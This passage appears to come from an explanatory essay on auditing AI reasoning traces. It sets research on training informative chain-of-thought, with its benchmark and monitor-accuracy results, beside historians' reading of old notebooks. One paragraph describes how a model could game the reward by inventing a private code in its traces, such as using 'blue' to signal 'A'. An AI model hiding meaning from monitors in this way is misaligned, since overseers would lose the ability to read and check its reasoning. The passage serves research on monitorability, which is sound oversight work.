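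Agreement between readers is much weaker evidence if they are not independent. Two people who know how an incident ended may both read that knowledge into the text, a risk American appeals courts have recognized when police officers interpret recorded calls. Two copies of the same language model could agree on all 100 uses and be wrong about every one. A person and a model from another developer would be a better pair, if neither has seen the other's reading or knows the outcome.

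### Training for informative traces

All of these methods are easier to apply if the trace contains enough information. To encourage this, Anwar and colleagues propose an extra stage of training that rewards the model for traces that make its output more predictable. They measure predictability with mutual information, the same quantity used earlier to measure the outsider's deficit.

The model answers the same question several times, producing a trace and an output each time. The training program then calculates how probable the model finds each output after its own trace, and compares this with the average over all the traces in the group:

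reward for trace i = [log P(output i | trace i) − log (average over k of P(output i | trace k))] / length of output i.

All the probabilities are also conditional on the question. Suppose there are two traces and the output is the single token "A". The model would write "A" with probability 0.8 after the first trace and 0.2 after the second. The average is 0.5, so the reward for the first trace is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If the probability were 0.5 after both traces, neither would give any information about the output, and the reward would be zero. The researchers also capped the reward for traces that were already informative, so that training concentrated on the others.

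A model could exploit this reward by inventing a code, for instance by starting every trace that leads to "A" with the word "blue". A second part of the objective discourages such codes by penalizing the model when its outputs after a trace differ from those the starting model would have produced after the same trace. The starting model did not associate "blue" with "A", so using the word as a code would incur this penalty.

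In effect, the starting model acts as the key. This keeps meanings stable, but it would also preserve any private meanings the model already had. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their objective addresses only the first of three problems: a trace may lack the information, contain it in a form the reader can't understand, or state it clearly to a reader who still draws the wrong conclusion. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, a 2026 paper that shares several authors with theirs, had already shown that information in the trace is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

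To test the method on compressed reasoning, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty until its traces on science questions were about a third of their original length. A language model scored the traces for legibility and coverage on Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scales, and the researchers combined the two scores. They then applied the new training.

| Test | Share of the lost score regained | Share of the token savings kept |
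|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

These are shares of a small loss, since compression had lowered the average science score only from 3.79 to 3.48. Compression lowered accuracy on AIME more, from 77.9 to 58.8 per cent, and the new training raised it only to 64.2 per cent.

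The improvement shows in a multiple-choice question about neural networks. In the compressed trace, the model picked option H and dismissed the others with the remark that "many are false". After the new training, it went through the options one by one and picked H again. This time it gave brief, checkable reasons for rejecting five of the alternatives, though it called several others false without giving a reason.

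In this experiment, rewarding the model for writing more did about as well, so the more elaborate objective may not have been necessary. That objective did better when a small DeepSeek model responded to potentially harmful requests. Training with it shortened the model's traces from 482 to 429 tokens on average, yet a monitor that read part of a trace could better predict whether the answer would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 63.8 to 74.6 per cent. Rewarding length instead lowered it from 63.8 to 58.6 per cent.

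Training of this kind improves future traces but can't recover the meaning of an old one. In one mathematics problem, the compressed model missed an exception, counted one solution too many and answered 150. After the new training, it accounted for the exception and answered 149. The second trace is easier to check, but it records different reasoning, so an auditor could not use it to learn how the model reached 150.

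### What historians can and cannot do

Newman and Principe could repeat Starkey's experiments, but they couldn't have him write the notebook again. A developer who has kept a copy of a model can give it the same question a hundred times, or change one fact in the question and see what happens to the answer.

However, each rerun is a new attempt. If the condition that b and c are different appears in 90 of 100 reruns, the auditor learns that the model usually uses it. But the model may not have used it in the original trace, where it doesn't appear.

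An auditor can get closer to the original by cutting the trace at some point and having the model continue from there many times, which no historian can do with Pepys. If adding the next passage changes how often the model reaches the same answer, that passage mattered. Anwar and colleagues applied this test to GPT-OSS-120B on science questions, before any compression. Only 42 per cent of its traces contained a passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer by more than ten percentage points. In the rest, the model may have settled on the answer before it wrote anything, or many small steps may have contributed. Either way, the test gives an auditor some idea of which passages to read most carefully.

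Historians have some advantages over people who audit models. They can compare a notebook with the writer's letters and published books, and with what contemporaries meant by the same words. But a term that a model picked up in training may occur only in its traces, which the developer may not release. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave the leading closed models out of their study because the companies provide only summaries of the reasoning. Outsiders also can't rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. Even an open model has to be run properly, since a faulty host led DeepSeek-R1 to produce gibberish.

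Historians can also work slowly. Berndt could spend decades on Ramanujan's notebooks, but a single set of experiments on reasoning models can produce tens of thousands of traces, so other models will have to read most of them. The models doing the reading were trained on much of the same text as the models that wrote the traces, so they may interpret a passage that would puzzle a person without flagging it as unclear.
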